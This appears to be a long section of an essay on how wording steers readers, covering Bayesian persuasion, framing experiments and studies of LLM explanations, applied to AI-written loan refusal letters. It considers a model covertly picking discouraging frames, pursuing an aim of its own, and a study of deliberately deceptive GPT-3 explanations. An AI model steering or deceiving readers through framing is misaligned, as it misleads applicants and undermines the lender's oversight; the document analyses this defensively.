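The selection formula takes s as given and does not explain why two accurate wordings would lead to different choices. In a standard economic model of persuasion, two wordings that report the same facts should lead to the same choice.

In this model, called Bayesian persuasion, a sender decides what information a receiver will get. The best-known example, from Kamenica and Gentzkow's *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011), involves a prosecutor who wants convictions and a judge who wants to be right. The judge believes 30% of defendants are guilty and convicts when guilt is at least as likely as innocence, so without further evidence the judge would acquit everyone. The prosecutor commits to an investigation that always points to guilt when the defendant is guilty, and does so with probability 3/7 when the defendant is innocent. It points to guilt in 0.3 + 0.7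 × 3/7 = 60% of cases. Half of those defendants are guilty, which is just enough for the judge to convict them all.

The model assumes that the receiver knows the sender's rule for turning facts into messages, starts with a definite belief, updates it by the laws of probability and then makes the best choice given the updated belief. The sender can therefore influence the receiver only through that rule, not through wording. The investigator could write "the evidence points to guilt" or "the evidence does not point to innocence", and the judge would draw the same conclusion. If a lender's readers behaved this way, fixing what each letter reports would be enough to keep the letters neutral.

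*Information Design with Large Language Models* (Dütting, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) drops part of that assumption. In its model, the frame sets the reader's starting belief, possibly in a way the rules of probability don't justify, and the reader then updates correctly on the facts. The lender's design is close to the paper's "framing-only" case, in which the rule linking facts to messages is fixed and the sender chooses only the frame.

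They illustrate it with another prosecutor, who recommends conviction for every guilty defendant and half of the innocent ones. (The paper's text swaps the two groups, but its figures fit only this version.) If the judge starts by thinking that 33% of defendants are guilty, a recommendation to convict raises this to 0.33 / (0.33 + 0.335), or 49.6%, so the judge acquits everyone. If the prosecutor's style of argument raises the starting belief to one third, the same recommendation brings it to exactly 50%, and the judge follows every recommendation to convict. The conviction rate rises from 0 to about 66%, although neither the evidence nor the rule has changed.

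An applicant can be near a similar threshold. Someone who thinks a review is worth the trouble only if it has at least a 20% chance of success will behave differently if their estimate rises from 19% to 20%. Other applicants have other thresholds, so across a million letters these jumps should average out to a more gradual shift, like the one in the selection formula.

The jump also makes the sender's gain fragile. Dütting and colleagues prove that when the rule is fixed, a tiny error in predicting the reader's belief can wipe out the benefit of a frame. They also prove that finding a nearly optimal belief to induce is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently in every case. That gives readers only limited protection, since a writer can profit from a frame that is merely good and can test a short list of wordings one by one. When the sender chooses both the rule and the frame, however,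 small prediction errors reduce the gain only slightly. Fixing the facts and reasons in a decision record therefore protects fidelity and also leaves a would-be persuader less room for error.

A frame can also change which possibilities a reader distinguishes. *Information Design with Frame Choice* (Evsyukova, Innocenti and Lomys, 2024) gives the example of a bank adviser who wants a household to take a floating-rate loan. Interest rates will stay low with probability 30%, rise mildly with probability 65% or rise sharply with probability 5%, and a sharp rise would be very costly for the household. If the household understands all three possibilities, the adviser can get it to take the loan at most 60% of the time. If it thinks only of "low" and "high" rates, and imagines a high rate as a mild rise, the adviser can recommend the loan even when a sharp rise is coming, and succeeds 70% of the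 time.

Explaining more does not always protect the household. If the household's vague idea of a "high" rate already includes some fear of a sharp rise, the adviser succeeds only 57% of the time (17/30) without spelling out the three cases. Spelling them out brings the figure back to 60%. The adviser in this example also chooses when to recommend the loan, which a decision layer would prevent. Still, requiring letters to give more detail would not by itself make them neutral.

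Checking that every statement is true would not rule out steering readers either. *Persuasion with Verifiable Information* (2025) studies a sender who can make only verifiable statements but chooses which ones to make. Under some conditions, the paper finds, this sender does as well as one who could commit to any disclosure rule in advance. Wording can also carry signals to other AI systems, and *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) adapts Bayesian persuasion to such readers.

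### Discounting, ceilings and missing feedback

Readers can learn to discount a writer's phrasing, which is one reason to expect smaller effects. If applicants know that a lender's letters always make reviews sound hopeless, they can ignore the tone and look at the figures. A fully rational reader who knew exactly how the writer chose among equivalent wordings would be influenced by the choice only if it revealed something about the case.

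Most applicants are not in that position. They may receive only one refusal from a given lender, and they never see the wordings it did not send. Knowing that a message is slanted also protects readers less when the message contains real information. Kamenica and Gentzkow's judge knows that the prosecutor designed the investigation to maximise convictions, and still convicts twice as many people as are guilty. In *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (2025), a sender discloses results selectively and the receiver allows for this. Under the paper's conditions, the receiver still ends up with the same beliefs the sender could have produced by committing to a rule in advance.

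Effects may also have a ceiling. If 20% of applicants would normally ask for a review, no letter can reduce that by more than 20 points, and people with a strong reason to ask will do so whatever the tone. *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion* (2024) found signs that making language models larger would soon stop making their political messages more persuasive. That forecast covered only the models of the time and only the effect of size. It also concerned the average message's persuasiveness, whereas selection depends on the spread between messages. A ceiling on s would limit what any writer could achieve, but r could still keep rising.

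The strongest practical objection is that training can't reward a model for steering readers without feedback about them. If nobody records who asked for a review, and no training score correlates with it, a model has no pressure to steer readers even if it can predict the effect of each wording. The remaining risk is that a model acquires an aim of its own some other way, in which case general knowledge of people might be enough to make r greater than zero.

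However, feedback is easy to get. Suppose the lender sends each of ten wordings to 1,000 applicants, about 20% of whom ask for a review. Chance alone would shift each observed rate by about 1.3 points, so with s = 2 the observed rates would correlate at about 0.85 with the true ones. The lender could match the accuracy of the most able writer in the table with 10,000 letters and a spreadsheet, and picking the best of the ten wordings would gain it about 2.6 points.

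## Experiments on people: equivalent wordings, different choices

Since about 1980, psychologists have given different groups of people the same facts in different words and counted how many in each group choose each option. A lender that sent ten wordings to 10,000 applicants and compared the responses would be running this kind of experiment. Many such experiments find large differences between the groups. Psychologists disagree about the cause, and the disagreement matters more when a machine picks the words.

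### Lives, tumours and ground beef

Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked students to imagine a disease that would kill 600 people and to choose between two programmes against it. One group of 152 read that the first programme would save 200 people, while the second had a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose the first programme. Another group of 155 read the same outcomes described as deaths. Under the first programme, 400 people would die, while under the second there was a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that all 600 would. In this group, 22% chose the first programme.

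Prospect theory, Tversky and Kahneman's account of how people choose under risk, explains the reversal. People judge an outcome as a gain or a loss from some starting point, and each further life or dollar counts for a little less than the one before. Suppose, for illustration, that n lives feel worth √n. Readers told how many people will be "saved" start from 600 deaths and count gains. Saving 200 people for certain is then worth 14.1, while a one-in-three chance of saving 600 is worth 24.5 / 3 = 8.2, so they prefer the certain option. Readers told how many will "die" start from no deaths and count losses. To them, 400 certain deaths feel like a loss of 20 and a two-in-three chance of 600 deaths feels like a loss of 16.3, so they prefer the gamble.

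A year later a medical version used realistic statistics. McNeil, Pauker and colleagues (1982), in *On the elicitation of preferences for alternative therapies*, asked 238 patients, 491 graduate students and 424 physicians to imagine having lung cancer and choose between surgery and radiation. Of 100 people who have surgery, 90 survive the operation and its aftermath, 68 are alive after one year and 34 after five. For radiation the figures are 100, 77 and 22. Some participants saw these numbers and others the matching numbers of deaths. According to Tversky and Kahneman, in *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions*, 18% preferred radiation in the survival version and 44% in the mortality version. Experienced physicians were no less affected than patients. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that cutting the immediate risk of death from 10% to zero seems a bigger improvement than raising immediate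 survival from 90% to 100%.

*How Consumers Are Affected by the Framing of Attribute Information* (Levin and Gaeth, 1988) reports that consumers rated ground beef more favourably when it was labelled "75% lean" than when it was labelled "25% fat". The difference was smaller after they tasted the meat.

*All Frames Are Not Created Equal* (Levin, Schneider and Gaeth, 1998) sorts such experiments into three types, which Sher and McKenzie's short review *Framing Effects* also uses. The examples in the last column are invented, and in the first, the lender also offers a smaller loan.

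| Type | What varies | Usual result | Example for a refused applicant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky choice | Whether a safe and a risky option appear as gains or as losses | More people choose the safe option when both appear as gains | "Get $4,000 of the $12,000 for certain" or "give up $8,000 of it for certain", against a gamble on the full sum |
| Attribute | Whether one feature appears as its good share or its bad share | People rate the thing higher when they read the good share | "One review in five changes the decision" or "four in five leave it unchanged" |
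| Goal | Whether the text gives the benefit of acting or the cost of not acting | The cost of not acting usually persuades more people | "If you ask within 30 days, we will look again" or "if you do not ask within 30 days, we will not look again" |

All three types involve equivalent frames. Emphasis framing instead presents different facts, all of them true. *Effects of News Frames on Perceived Risk, Emotions, and Learning* describes it as suggesting a perspective by stressing some aspects of a topic over others. Two letters differ in emphasis if one opens with the right to a review and the other leaves it until the last paragraph, or if only one mentions last year's success rate. Readers who respond differently to two such letters needn't be inconsistent, since one group may have learned something the other did not. Emphasis is easier for a designer to control than equivalent framing, because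 a program can require a given fact in a given place but has to state that fact in some frame.

### How large the effects are

The disease problem's gap of 50 percentage points is at the high end for framing effects. In 2014 a collaboration called Many Labs repeated the experiment with more than 6,000 people in 36 samples and found an effect of about 0.6 standard deviations, roughly half the original size. In Anton Kühberger's 1998 meta-analysis of 136 papers on risky choice, the average framing effect was smaller still, at about 0.3 standard deviations.

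More recent experiments also find a moderate framing effect. In *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes*, McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2025) had each participant answer both forms of the disease problem. Participants chose the certain option 71% of the time when the text described lives saved and 55% of the time when it described deaths. (These figures cover only the 53% of participants who passed a fairly hard comprehension question.) The effect also appears when no lives or money are at stake. *Loss aversion, the endowment effect, and gain-loss framing shape preferences* describes an experiment with 601 people who could either learn one piece of trivia for certain or gamble on learning three. More of them gambled when the text described the same choice as losing facts they would otherwise have learned.

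Results for public policy are less consistent. *Framing social policy preferences*, a review of experiments on subjects such as pensions and benefits, found clear effects in about 30% of studies, none in 9%, and most often mixed results. In one typical study with a clear effect, opposition to raising the retirement age fell from 38.3% to 33.4% after people read a text stressing the need for reform. In the most dramatic one, 70% of respondents changed their minds about a universal basic income after learning how it would affect their household's income and poverty, but that is better described as giving people information than as changing the wording.

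Even the 16-point gap in the recent disease experiment is far larger than the 2-point spread assumed earlier for the wordings of a refusal letter. But these experiments compare two opposed frames, and most paraphrases of a letter differ less. In the disease problem, both programmes also have the same expected number of deaths, so participants have little reason to prefer either, and their choice doesn't affect them. An applicant who badly needs the money has a reason to ask for a review, and a change of frame may not outweigh it.

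Framing tends to have less effect when readers have other information, such as having tasted the beef or knowing the subject. Strong prior opinions can reverse the effect, as Holmes and colleagues note in a study described below. Flusberg, Holmes and colleagues (2024) conclude in a review that framing is powerful but never inevitable, because readers can always reframe an issue for themselves. A first-time applicant would find it hard to reframe a refusal, since few people know what share of loan reviews normally succeed.

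### What a choice of frame tells the listener

Prospect theory explains framing effects by how a frame affects the reader. A rival explanation, information leakage, is that a speaker's choice of frame gives the listener information. *Do People Explicitly Make a Frame Choice Based on the Reference Point?* (Honda, Shirasuna and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a 500 ml glass containing 250 ml of water. People tend to call it "half full" if it started empty and "half empty" if it started full. The two phrases describe the same amount of water, but a listener who hears "half empty" can reasonably guess that the glass was full earlier.

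Such frames are therefore logically equivalent under the theory, which also has a stricter standard, information equivalence. Two frames meet it only if a listener can learn nothing relevant from the speaker's choice between them. "85% of patients survive" and "15% of patients die" do not meet it if doctors tend to quote survival rates for treatments they think well of.

Suppose, for illustration, that half of new treatments are better than the old one and half are worse. Doctors quote the survival rate for 80% of the better treatments and 50% of the worse ones, and the death rate for the rest. A patient who hears a survival rate should put the chance that the treatment is better at 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.25) = 62%. A patient who hears a death rate should put it at 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.25) = 29%. The statistic is the same in both cases. The death rate moves the patient further from 50% because doctors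 in this example use it less often.

McKenzie and Nelson tested both halves of this account in 2003, and McKenzie and colleagues summarise the results. Speakers chose their phrase according to whether the cup had been full or empty, and listeners who read "half empty" tended to infer that it had been full. Speakers usually describe containers by how full they are, and listeners drew a stronger conclusion from "half empty" than from "half full", the same asymmetry as in the invented example.

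Sher and McKenzie then tested whether this inference affects what people do. They gave each participant a full cup of water and an empty one, and asked them to pour half the water into the empty cup, then place either "a half-empty cup" or "a half-full cup" at the edge of the table. Although both cups now held the same amount, participants who heard "half-empty" were more likely to pick the cup that had started full.

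*Information leakage from logically equivalent frames* also extended the idea from reference points to attitudes. An earlier experiment had found that people playing research managers gave a team a bigger budget when told that 30 of its 50 projects had succeeded than when told that 20 had failed. Sher and McKenzie asked other people to describe such a team's record to a manager. Those who had read that the team was outstanding were more likely to report its successes than those who had read that it was poor. A manager who hears about successes can therefore infer that the speaker rates the team highly. Sher and McKenzie call this an implicit recommendation. If the choice between "one review in five" and "four reviews in five" in a refusal letter works the same way, the applicant reads advice that is not in the decision record.

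### Testing whether listeners really reason this way

Even if people draw inferences from frames, those inferences may not cause the framing effect. Leong, McKenzie and colleagues (2017) used a relay to separate these two questions in *The Role of Inference in Attribute Framing Effects*. Their participants read about a high-school basketball player who either "made 40% of his shots" or "missed 60%".

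1. One group rated how valuable the player would be to a team. The average was 4.93 out of 10 for "made" and 3.42 for "missed", an ordinary framing effect.
2. A second group guessed how well a typical player shoots. Those who read "made" guessed that typical players make 42% of their shots, and those who read "missed" guessed 49%.
3. A third group read both figures for the player, so they saw no one-sided frame. Each of them also received one guess from the second group as background information. The average rating was 5.50 among people whose guess came from a "made" reader and 4.46 among people whose guess came from a "missed" reader.

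The inference alone reproduced a framing effect of 0.40 standard deviations, compared with 0.81 for the frames themselves. The difference was not statistically significant, so it is unclear from this experiment whether inference accounts for all of the effect or about half. The third group was also given the inference as a stated fact, which may carry more weight than a guess.

A second experiment tested whether knowledge makes the inference unnecessary. People who got every question wrong in a quiz about professional basketball rated a player 2.27 points higher after reading "made" than after reading "missed". For people with perfect scores, the fitted difference was 0.56. The same people showed no reduction in the effect on a question about a medical treatment, where knowing basketball didn't help. This fits the leakage account well, but the pattern held only among women. Men showed no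 framing effect on the basketball question at any level of knowledge.

If listeners treat a frame as a hint from the speaker, the framing effect should fade when the speaker had no choice of words or is an opponent they shouldn't trust. Ghasemi, Harris and Newell (2025), in *From preference shifts to information leaks*, tested both predictions in six preregistered experiments with 1,211 people. Making speaker and listener rivals consistently reduced the effect. Reducing the speaker's apparent freedom to choose a frame weakened it only occasionally, mostly when the same participants saw both versions of a problem.

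The first result is good evidence that people consider who is talking. The second fits the theory less well. A frame the speaker had to use reveals nothing about the speaker's opinion, so a careful reasoner would ignore it, but many participants didn't. Readers may apply a habit from ordinary conversation without checking whether it suits the case. Or part of the effect may come from something other than inference, such as the pleasant associations of "lean".

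In *How syntax promotes stereotypes* (Holmes, Wu and colleagues, 2026), 1,593 participants read short reports that two groups of children did equally well at maths. The wording was either "girls do just as well as boys", which makes boys the standard of comparison, or the reverse. Participants then had to say which group was naturally better. In a separate task, they had to work out what a journalist privately believed from the order in which the journalist named two groups. People who did better on that task were also more likely to be swayed by the order in the report, so skill at inferring a writer's beliefs seems to be part of how the effect works.

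Some readers resisted the effect of the wording. After giving their answer, participants identified the part of the report that had influenced them most. In the experiment on girls and boys, 29% did not cite any of the sentences that compared the two. Of these, 77% favoured boys after reading "girls do just as well as boys", but only 35% did after reading the reverse. Among those who cited one of the sentences, the figures were 51% and 29%. Holmes and colleagues think these readers noticed the stereotype and discounted it, though they admit the evidence is indirect. When the report compared children from Wyoming and Montana, about whom people hold no stereotype in maths, citing the sentences made no significant difference. Readers seem to resist a hint when they recognise it as a familiar kind of unfairness, which they are unlikely to do with a sentence like "Four reviews in five leave the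 decision unchanged".

### Bias, or a reasonable guess

Tversky and Kahneman regarded framing effects as failures of reason. A rational person's preference between two options should not depend on how the options are described, a principle called description invariance. In their 1986 article, they concluded that no single theory could both set the standard for rational choice and describe what people actually do.

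They also had evidence that framing can cost people money. In one problem, participants faced two choices at once. The first was between a sure gain of $240 and a 25% chance of $1,000. The second was between a sure loss of $750 and a 75% chance of losing $1,000. Most people (73%) took the sure gain and the risky loss, and only 3% took the opposite pair. Adding up each pair gives the following:

- the popular pair offers a 25% chance to win $240 and a 75% chance to lose $760;
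- the unpopular pair offers a 25% chance to win $250 and a 75% chance to lose $750.

The unpopular pair is better whatever happens. When another group saw the sums already added up, all 86 people chose it.

McKenzie and colleagues reply that description invariance rests on two assumptions that often fail. One is information equivalence, which the cup experiments undermine. The other is that a rational person always has a definite preference. Someone may value a hat at somewhere between $10 and $20 without having an exact figure, and rationality doesn't require one. If neither option is better by a person's own values, choosing one under the first frame and the other under the second is inconsistent but harmless. They accept that inconsistent choices can combine badly, as in the money problem, but doubt that such cases are common outside laboratories.

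In one experiment, participants considered a doctor who could say either that a treatment cures 80% of patients or that 20% remain sick. A pie chart showed them that the two statements were equivalent. Just over half still said it would be in a patient's interest to be influenced by the doctor's choice of words, and arguments for and against this view did not significantly change their answers. Kahneman had written that people who show framing effects "wish their minds were able to avoid them", but this appears to be false for many people.

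The leakage account is convincing for attributes such as fat content, but much less so for the disease problem. Both programmes in that problem are described in the same frame, so it is hard to see how "saved" could hint that the one with the certain outcome is better. McKenzie and colleagues say that nobody has established such a link, and they rely on indefinite preferences instead. Each account therefore probably explains part of the evidence.

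Which explanation of framing is correct matters when a language model picks the frame. If framing is a bias, the wording pushes readers towards a choice for no good reason, whoever wrote it, and a lender should look for the wordings that push least.

If it is reasonable for readers to draw inferences from how a choice is framed, those inferences are useful only when the speaker chose the frame for a relevant reason. When a good doctor says "85% survive", the wording reflects the doctor's view of the treatment. A model might produce "four reviews in five leave the decision unchanged" because similar sentences were common in its training text, or because post-training rewarded letters that led to fewer reviews. An applicant who read the lender's letter the way they would listen to the doctor would infer that the lender thinks a review is pointless, when the lender has no view on the matter.

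Alternatively, the model might choose frames as a knowledgeable person does. It might read the file and pick the discouraging version for applicants whose reviews are likely to fail. The frame would then carry accurate information, but that information would come from the model's own assessment of the case, which the decision layer never made. This would defeat the purpose of the split more thoroughly than a random frame would.

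The argument from indefinite preferences also gives a lender little reassurance. According to that argument, an applicant who has no settled view on whether a review is worth the trouble makes no mistake by following the frame. But then whoever picks the frame decides whether the applicant asks for a review, and the applicant has no reason to object afterwards.

The experiments with rivals suggest that applicants who see the lender as an opponent should discount its hints, and some surely do. A warm and helpful letter probably makes them less likely to, because the exchange feels cooperative. Telling applicants that a computer had to use a fixed phrase may not help much, judging by how little it mattered when speakers had no choice of words.

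### Recommending for, recommending against

People who want to persuade are not especially good at picking frames. Psychologists in the Netherlands showed this by adapting the lung-cancer figures to a choice between two policies for helping new businesses. Under policy A, 90 of 100 new firms survive the first months and 30 survive five years. Under policy B, all 100 survive the first months but only 25 survive five years. The researchers asked 144 students whether an adviser should cite the survival or failure figures to be most persuasive. When the adviser was recommending one policy, 82% chose the survival figures, but only 29% did when the adviser was recommending against the other policy.

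With two options, recommending for A and recommending against B have the same aim. But the students matched the tone of the figures to the tone of the task. A follow-up experiment with slightly different numbers measured how much this weakened their recommendations. Among listeners, 68% chose A after reading about survivals and 41% after reading about failures, so survivals were the better frame for promoting A. Survivals were used by 69% of the speakers recommending for A, but only 43% of those recommending against B. If those speakers had written to those listeners, about 59% of listeners would have chosen A in the first case and 52% in the second. A writer that knew which frame worked and always used it would have led 68% to choose A.

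The samples were small, about 37 people per group, but the result suggests one reason why human framing does less damage than it could. People choose frames partly by habit and by what sounds pleasant, and their habits sometimes work against their purpose. A model that predicts readers well would not have this handicap, whatever its goal.

### "Some chance" and "not certain"

Probability phrases convey how likely an outcome is, but they also draw attention to either its happening or its not happening. Karl Halvor Teigen and Wibecke Brun found in 1999 that people assigned about the same numerical probability to "some possibility" and "quite uncertain". But when readers were told there was "some possibility" that a migraine treatment would help, they took this as a recommendation and were fairly willing to recommend the treatment themselves. They were less willing when told it was "quite uncertain"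 that the treatment would help. "Some possibility" draws attention to the treatment working, while "quite uncertain" draws attention to its failing. "There is some chance" and "it is not certain" differ in the same way.

Using numbers doesn't remove the problem, because a writer can still choose whether to say "more than" or "less than". Teigen and others later found that people took "these shoes cost less than" a certain sum as encouragement to buy and "these shoes cost more than" another sum as discouragement. When asked to encourage or discourage a buyer, speakers chose their phrases accordingly. In the invented loan record, 20% of last year's reviews changed the outcome. "More than one review in six succeeds" and "fewer than one review in four succeeds" are both true, as are "there is some chance that a review will change our decision" and "it is quite uncertain whether a review will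 change our decision".

Checkers that compare a letter with its record handle these phrases particularly badly. A checker that translates each phrase into a probability and compares it with 20% will treat the last two sentences as interchangeable. To tell them apart, it would also need a list of whether each phrase points towards success or failure. Such a list is feasible for a few dozen stock expressions, but a fluent model can always produce a phrase that isn't on it.

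### Remedies that researchers have tried

The most obvious remedy is to give both frames in one sentence: "Last year one review in five changed the decision, and four in five left it unchanged." This removes the choice between frames and most of what a reader could infer from it. In 1995 Kühberger found that the framing effect in the disease problem vanished when the certain option stated both numbers, such as 200 people saved and 400 not saved. But DeKay (2026), in *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete*, reports that the effect can persist even when the descriptions are complete, so a lender should not assume that mentioning both sides is enough.

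Giving both frames doesn't necessarily put readers' judgements midway between the two, either. In the basketball relay, people who read both "made" and "missed" gave higher ratings overall than people who read only one, and Leong and colleagues cite another study in which double frames led to relatively favourable judgements. One frame also has to come first. In the relay it was always "made", and a model that controlled the order would keep a little of its influence.

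Letting readers compare two complete versions has a limited effect. McKenzie and colleagues had people rate ground beef twice, once as "85% lean" and once as "15% fat", and 45% gave different ratings. The researchers then showed participants both descriptions side by side and told them that only the wording differed. Only 15% of participants changed their answers, and another 2% did so after also reading an argument on each side. People who had rated the beef differently tended to think that doing so was slightly reasonable, so they had no reason to correct it. Comparison helped more in the money problem because adding up the sums showed that one pair of options was plainly worse. Side-by-side presentation may work mainly when it exposes a mistake that readers recognise.

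A third approach is a standard format in which every letter gives only the number of successful reviews out of 100. Tversky and Kahneman argued in 1986 that framing effects would disappear if people converted every description into one common form before choosing. People do not do this on their own, but a program can do it for them. The model then can't choose the frame, but as with any template, the person who writes the standard may slant it, so the lender should choose the format openly and test it on readers.

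Charts and some questions may also reduce framing effects. In some attribute-framing experiments, asking about the side the text left out, such as how bad something is after describing its good share, reduced the effect, and a chart showing both shares eliminated it. But in the experiment on doctors, about half of participants still thought the wording should count after seeing a pie chart, presumably because the chart didn't show why the doctor chose those words.

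The leakage account implies that a letter should state the fact readers would otherwise guess. Knowledgeable basketball fans had little need for a hint about typical players, and the same would be true of a hint about this lender for an applicant who knew how often reviews succeed at others. The letter could say, "One review in five changed our decision last year, and the average among similar lenders was one in six." The decision record would have to contain that average, and the program would have to insert it in every letter, because a model free to choose the comparison could pick a flattering one. In the relay, readers' ratings of the same player depended on which benchmark they received.

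## Experiments that hold the AI's answer fixed and vary the explanation

Most of the framing experiments varied a sentence or two that psychologists had written. Some recent experiments are closer to the situation of an applicant reading a refusal letter. They give different groups the same AI answer with different text around it and measure whether people accept the answer, usually through reliance, which is how often a person follows an AI's answer, whether it is right or wrong.

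### The same prediction in four presentations

Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, recruited 320 people online. Half judged whether secondary-school students would pass a class, and the other half judged whether adults earned more than $108,000 a year. In each round, participants saw a prediction by OpenAI's GPT-4o and a table of facts about a person, such as study time and absences. They made their own choice, rated their confidence and then learned the right answer. They completed six practice rounds and then 20 real ones. GPT-4o was right in about 68% of the student cases and 72% to 76% of the income cases.

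A quarter of the participants saw only the prediction. The others also read an explanation in one of three styles, which the researchers produced by changing the last instruction in the prompt. In the table, p is how often chance alone would produce a difference at least as large.

| Group | Instruction for the explanation | Reliance compared with prediction alone | Participants more accurate than the AI |
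|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction alone | None | | 24 of 80 |
| Neutral | Give an explanation | Higher (p = 0.03) | 25 of 80 |
| Persuasive | Explain briefly in "a persuasive style" | Possibly higher (p about 0.09) | 18 of 80 |
| Extremely persuasive | Explain briefly in "a propaganda and logical fallacies style" | No significant difference | 19 of 80 |

Average accuracy did not differ significantly between the four groups, and neither did the match between people's confidence and their accuracy. The differences in the last column could also be due to chance. Reliance did change. The neutral explanations raised it most and it fell back with the extreme ones, whereas Marusich and colleagues had expected it to rise with persuasiveness. Participants also took much longer to decide after reading the extreme explanations, perhaps because they found them hard to believe.

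Explanations made people rely more on the AI but did not make them more accurate, although relying more on an AI that is right about 70% of the time normally would. An exploratory analysis, one the researchers had not originally planned, suggests why. People who saw only the prediction followed it more often when it was right than when it was wrong. Explanations raised reliance on wrong predictions at least as much as on right ones. For example, if reliance rises by 3 percentage points on right predictions and 7 on wrong ones, people gain 0.7 × 3 = 2.1 points of accuracy and lose 0.3 × 7 = 2.1, so their average accuracy stays the same.

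Even a 5-point rise on both would improve accuracy by only 2 points. With 80 people per group making 20 choices each, chance often produces a difference that large, so the experiment cannot rule out a small gain or loss in accuracy.

The participants were judging somebody else's case, as a loan officer does. But a loan applicant also has to decide whether to accept the system's answer, and one who accepts a mistaken refusal will not ask for a review. A calm, well-organised explanation could therefore leave more mistakes uncorrected, even though nobody asked the model to persuade.

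The experiment is less useful for deciding which wording a lender should choose. The only two groups that differed significantly were the one given a neutral explanation and the one given none, and a lender usually has to give reasons anyway.

The three styles also differed in the reasons they gave, not only in how persuasive they were. In one case, all three explanations predicted that a student whose parents had only finished high school would pass. The neutral explanation did not mention the parents' education. The persuasive one treated it as an obstacle ("despite having parents with only high school education"), while the extreme one cited it as evidence of a family that values education and said any other view would be "a baseless attack" on the student's potential. Readers may therefore have responded to the different reasons as well as the different tone.

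Each prompt asked GPT-4o to give its prediction before writing the explanation, but changing only the style instruction still changed the prediction in 2 of 58 income cases and 3 of 58 student cases. Marusich and colleagues dropped these cases from the experiment because all groups had to see the same prediction.

Some of the changes may be random, since a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. Still, 5 cases in 116 is about 4%, or roughly 43,000 in a million loan decisions. This is good evidence for having a separate program decide, since a lender that asks one model to both decide and explain may change some outcomes by asking for a friendlier letter.

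### Explanations that add reasons

In a design closer to the lender's system, one program makes a prediction and a language model only explains it. *Tell Me a Story! Narrative-Driven XAI with Large Language Models* (Martens, Hinns and colleagues, 2025) tested this design with GPT-4 and four surveys. (XAI stands for explainable AI.) GPT-4 received the prediction and a technical explanation of it. Some explanations were SHAP values, which score how much each fact pushed the prediction up or down. Others were counterfactuals, which describe a change in the facts that would have altered the prediction.

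According to Marusich and colleagues, general users found the narratives more convincing than the raw SHAP values in 93% of cases and more convincing than the raw counterfactuals in 90%. With SHAP, the narratives also tended to greatly improve people's understanding of how the prediction model reasoned. But they did not affect whether people agreed with its decisions.

This is encouraging for the split, because the text helped readers recover the reasons without measurably pushing them towards the outcome. The result is compatible with the rise in reliance in the other experiment, because Martens and colleagues compared a narrative with a technical explanation, while Marusich and colleagues compared an explanation with none.

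The narratives may be convincing partly because they contain more than the record. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* distinguishes plain descriptions, which only restate each factor and its score, from narratives, which link the factors into a story of cause and effect. *On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations* (2026) explicitly instructs the model to identify "the underlying cause-effect mechanisms" behind a prediction and to prefer active verbs.

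SHAP values do not contain such mechanisms. They could show that seven months in a job counted heavily against an applicant, but not why. If a model writes "because people in new jobs often lose them", it has added its own assumption, and the text fails the completeness test. *How good is my story?* (2024) notes that some of these assumptions can't be checked against the SHAP values, and for those it explores measures such as perplexity, which is roughly how improbable a text is under a language model. Perplexity may detect an odd assumption, but a false one that sounds plausible could score well.

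Experiments on false explanations show how much adding reasons to an answer can matter. In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) had 589 Americans rate 20 news headlines from 1 ("definitely false") to 5 ("definitely true"). An AI system then told them whether each headline was true, and they could revise their rating. About half the participants saw only the verdict, such as "This is FALSE", and the rest also saw an explanation by GPT-3. Around half of the verdicts were deliberately wrong.

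A wrong verdict on its own raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding an explanation moved the ratings a further 0.32 and 0.72 points in the same directions, increasing the effect of a wrong verdict by a little over 40%.

Danry and colleagues also found that deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did. They had not originally planned this comparison, and the difference may have another cause. People who already lean towards the truth have further to move when an AI contradicts them than when it agrees. Comparing wrong verdicts with and without an explanation gives better evidence, because the verdict is the same in both groups.

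Readers' belief in false headlines was 0.35 points lower when an explanation did not logically support the verdict than when it did. For true headlines, the difference was not significant. People who did better on a test of reflective thinking were not significantly less affected by wrong verdicts, with or without explanations. People who said they knew more about a topic were, if anything, more easily misled about false headlines.

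The earlier version of the paper, *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing* (2024), also covered trivia. In one sample item, it labels the statement "The black box in a plane is black" as true. Flight recorders are orange, so the explanation it labels deceptive is the correct one. The published results cover only headlines, but the mistake shows why researchers need to check the facts carefully in such experiments.

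False explanations were very effective here, but propaganda did not significantly raise reliance on GPT-4o's predictions. The most likely reason for the difference is that people judging students and incomes had the facts in front of them and learned the right answer after every choice. People judging headlines had neither advantage, and the explanations gave them new facts that they could not check. An applicant is somewhere in between, because they know their own income and employment history but not how the lender's rules work.

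### How sure the text sounds

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) studied tone and length more directly. They asked 301 people to estimate the probability that a language model had answered a question correctly. Participants saw the model's answer and explanation, but not the probability the model had assigned to the answer.

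With ordinary explanations, people could barely tell right answers from wrong ones. Given one of each, they would rate the right answer as more likely to be correct about 59% or 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models' own probabilities would favor the right answer 75% to 78% of the time. People also tended to overestimate the models' accuracy on multiple-choice questions.

In a second experiment, with 179 of the participants, models presented the same answer in nine ways, combining three levels of confidence (sure, somewhat sure or not sure) with three lengths of explanation (long, short or none). People trusted the answer much more when the text sounded sure. They also trusted it more when the explanation was longer, but the extra length did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their success at this was 54% with long explanations and 57% with a bare statement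 such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]", a difference that could easily be chance.

Asking for a different tone also changed the reasoning. GPT-3.5 correctly answered that two carts that collide and stick together have the same velocity afterward. When prompted to sound unsure, it gave the same answer but raised the doubt that the carts might be moving in different directions, which is impossible if they are stuck together.

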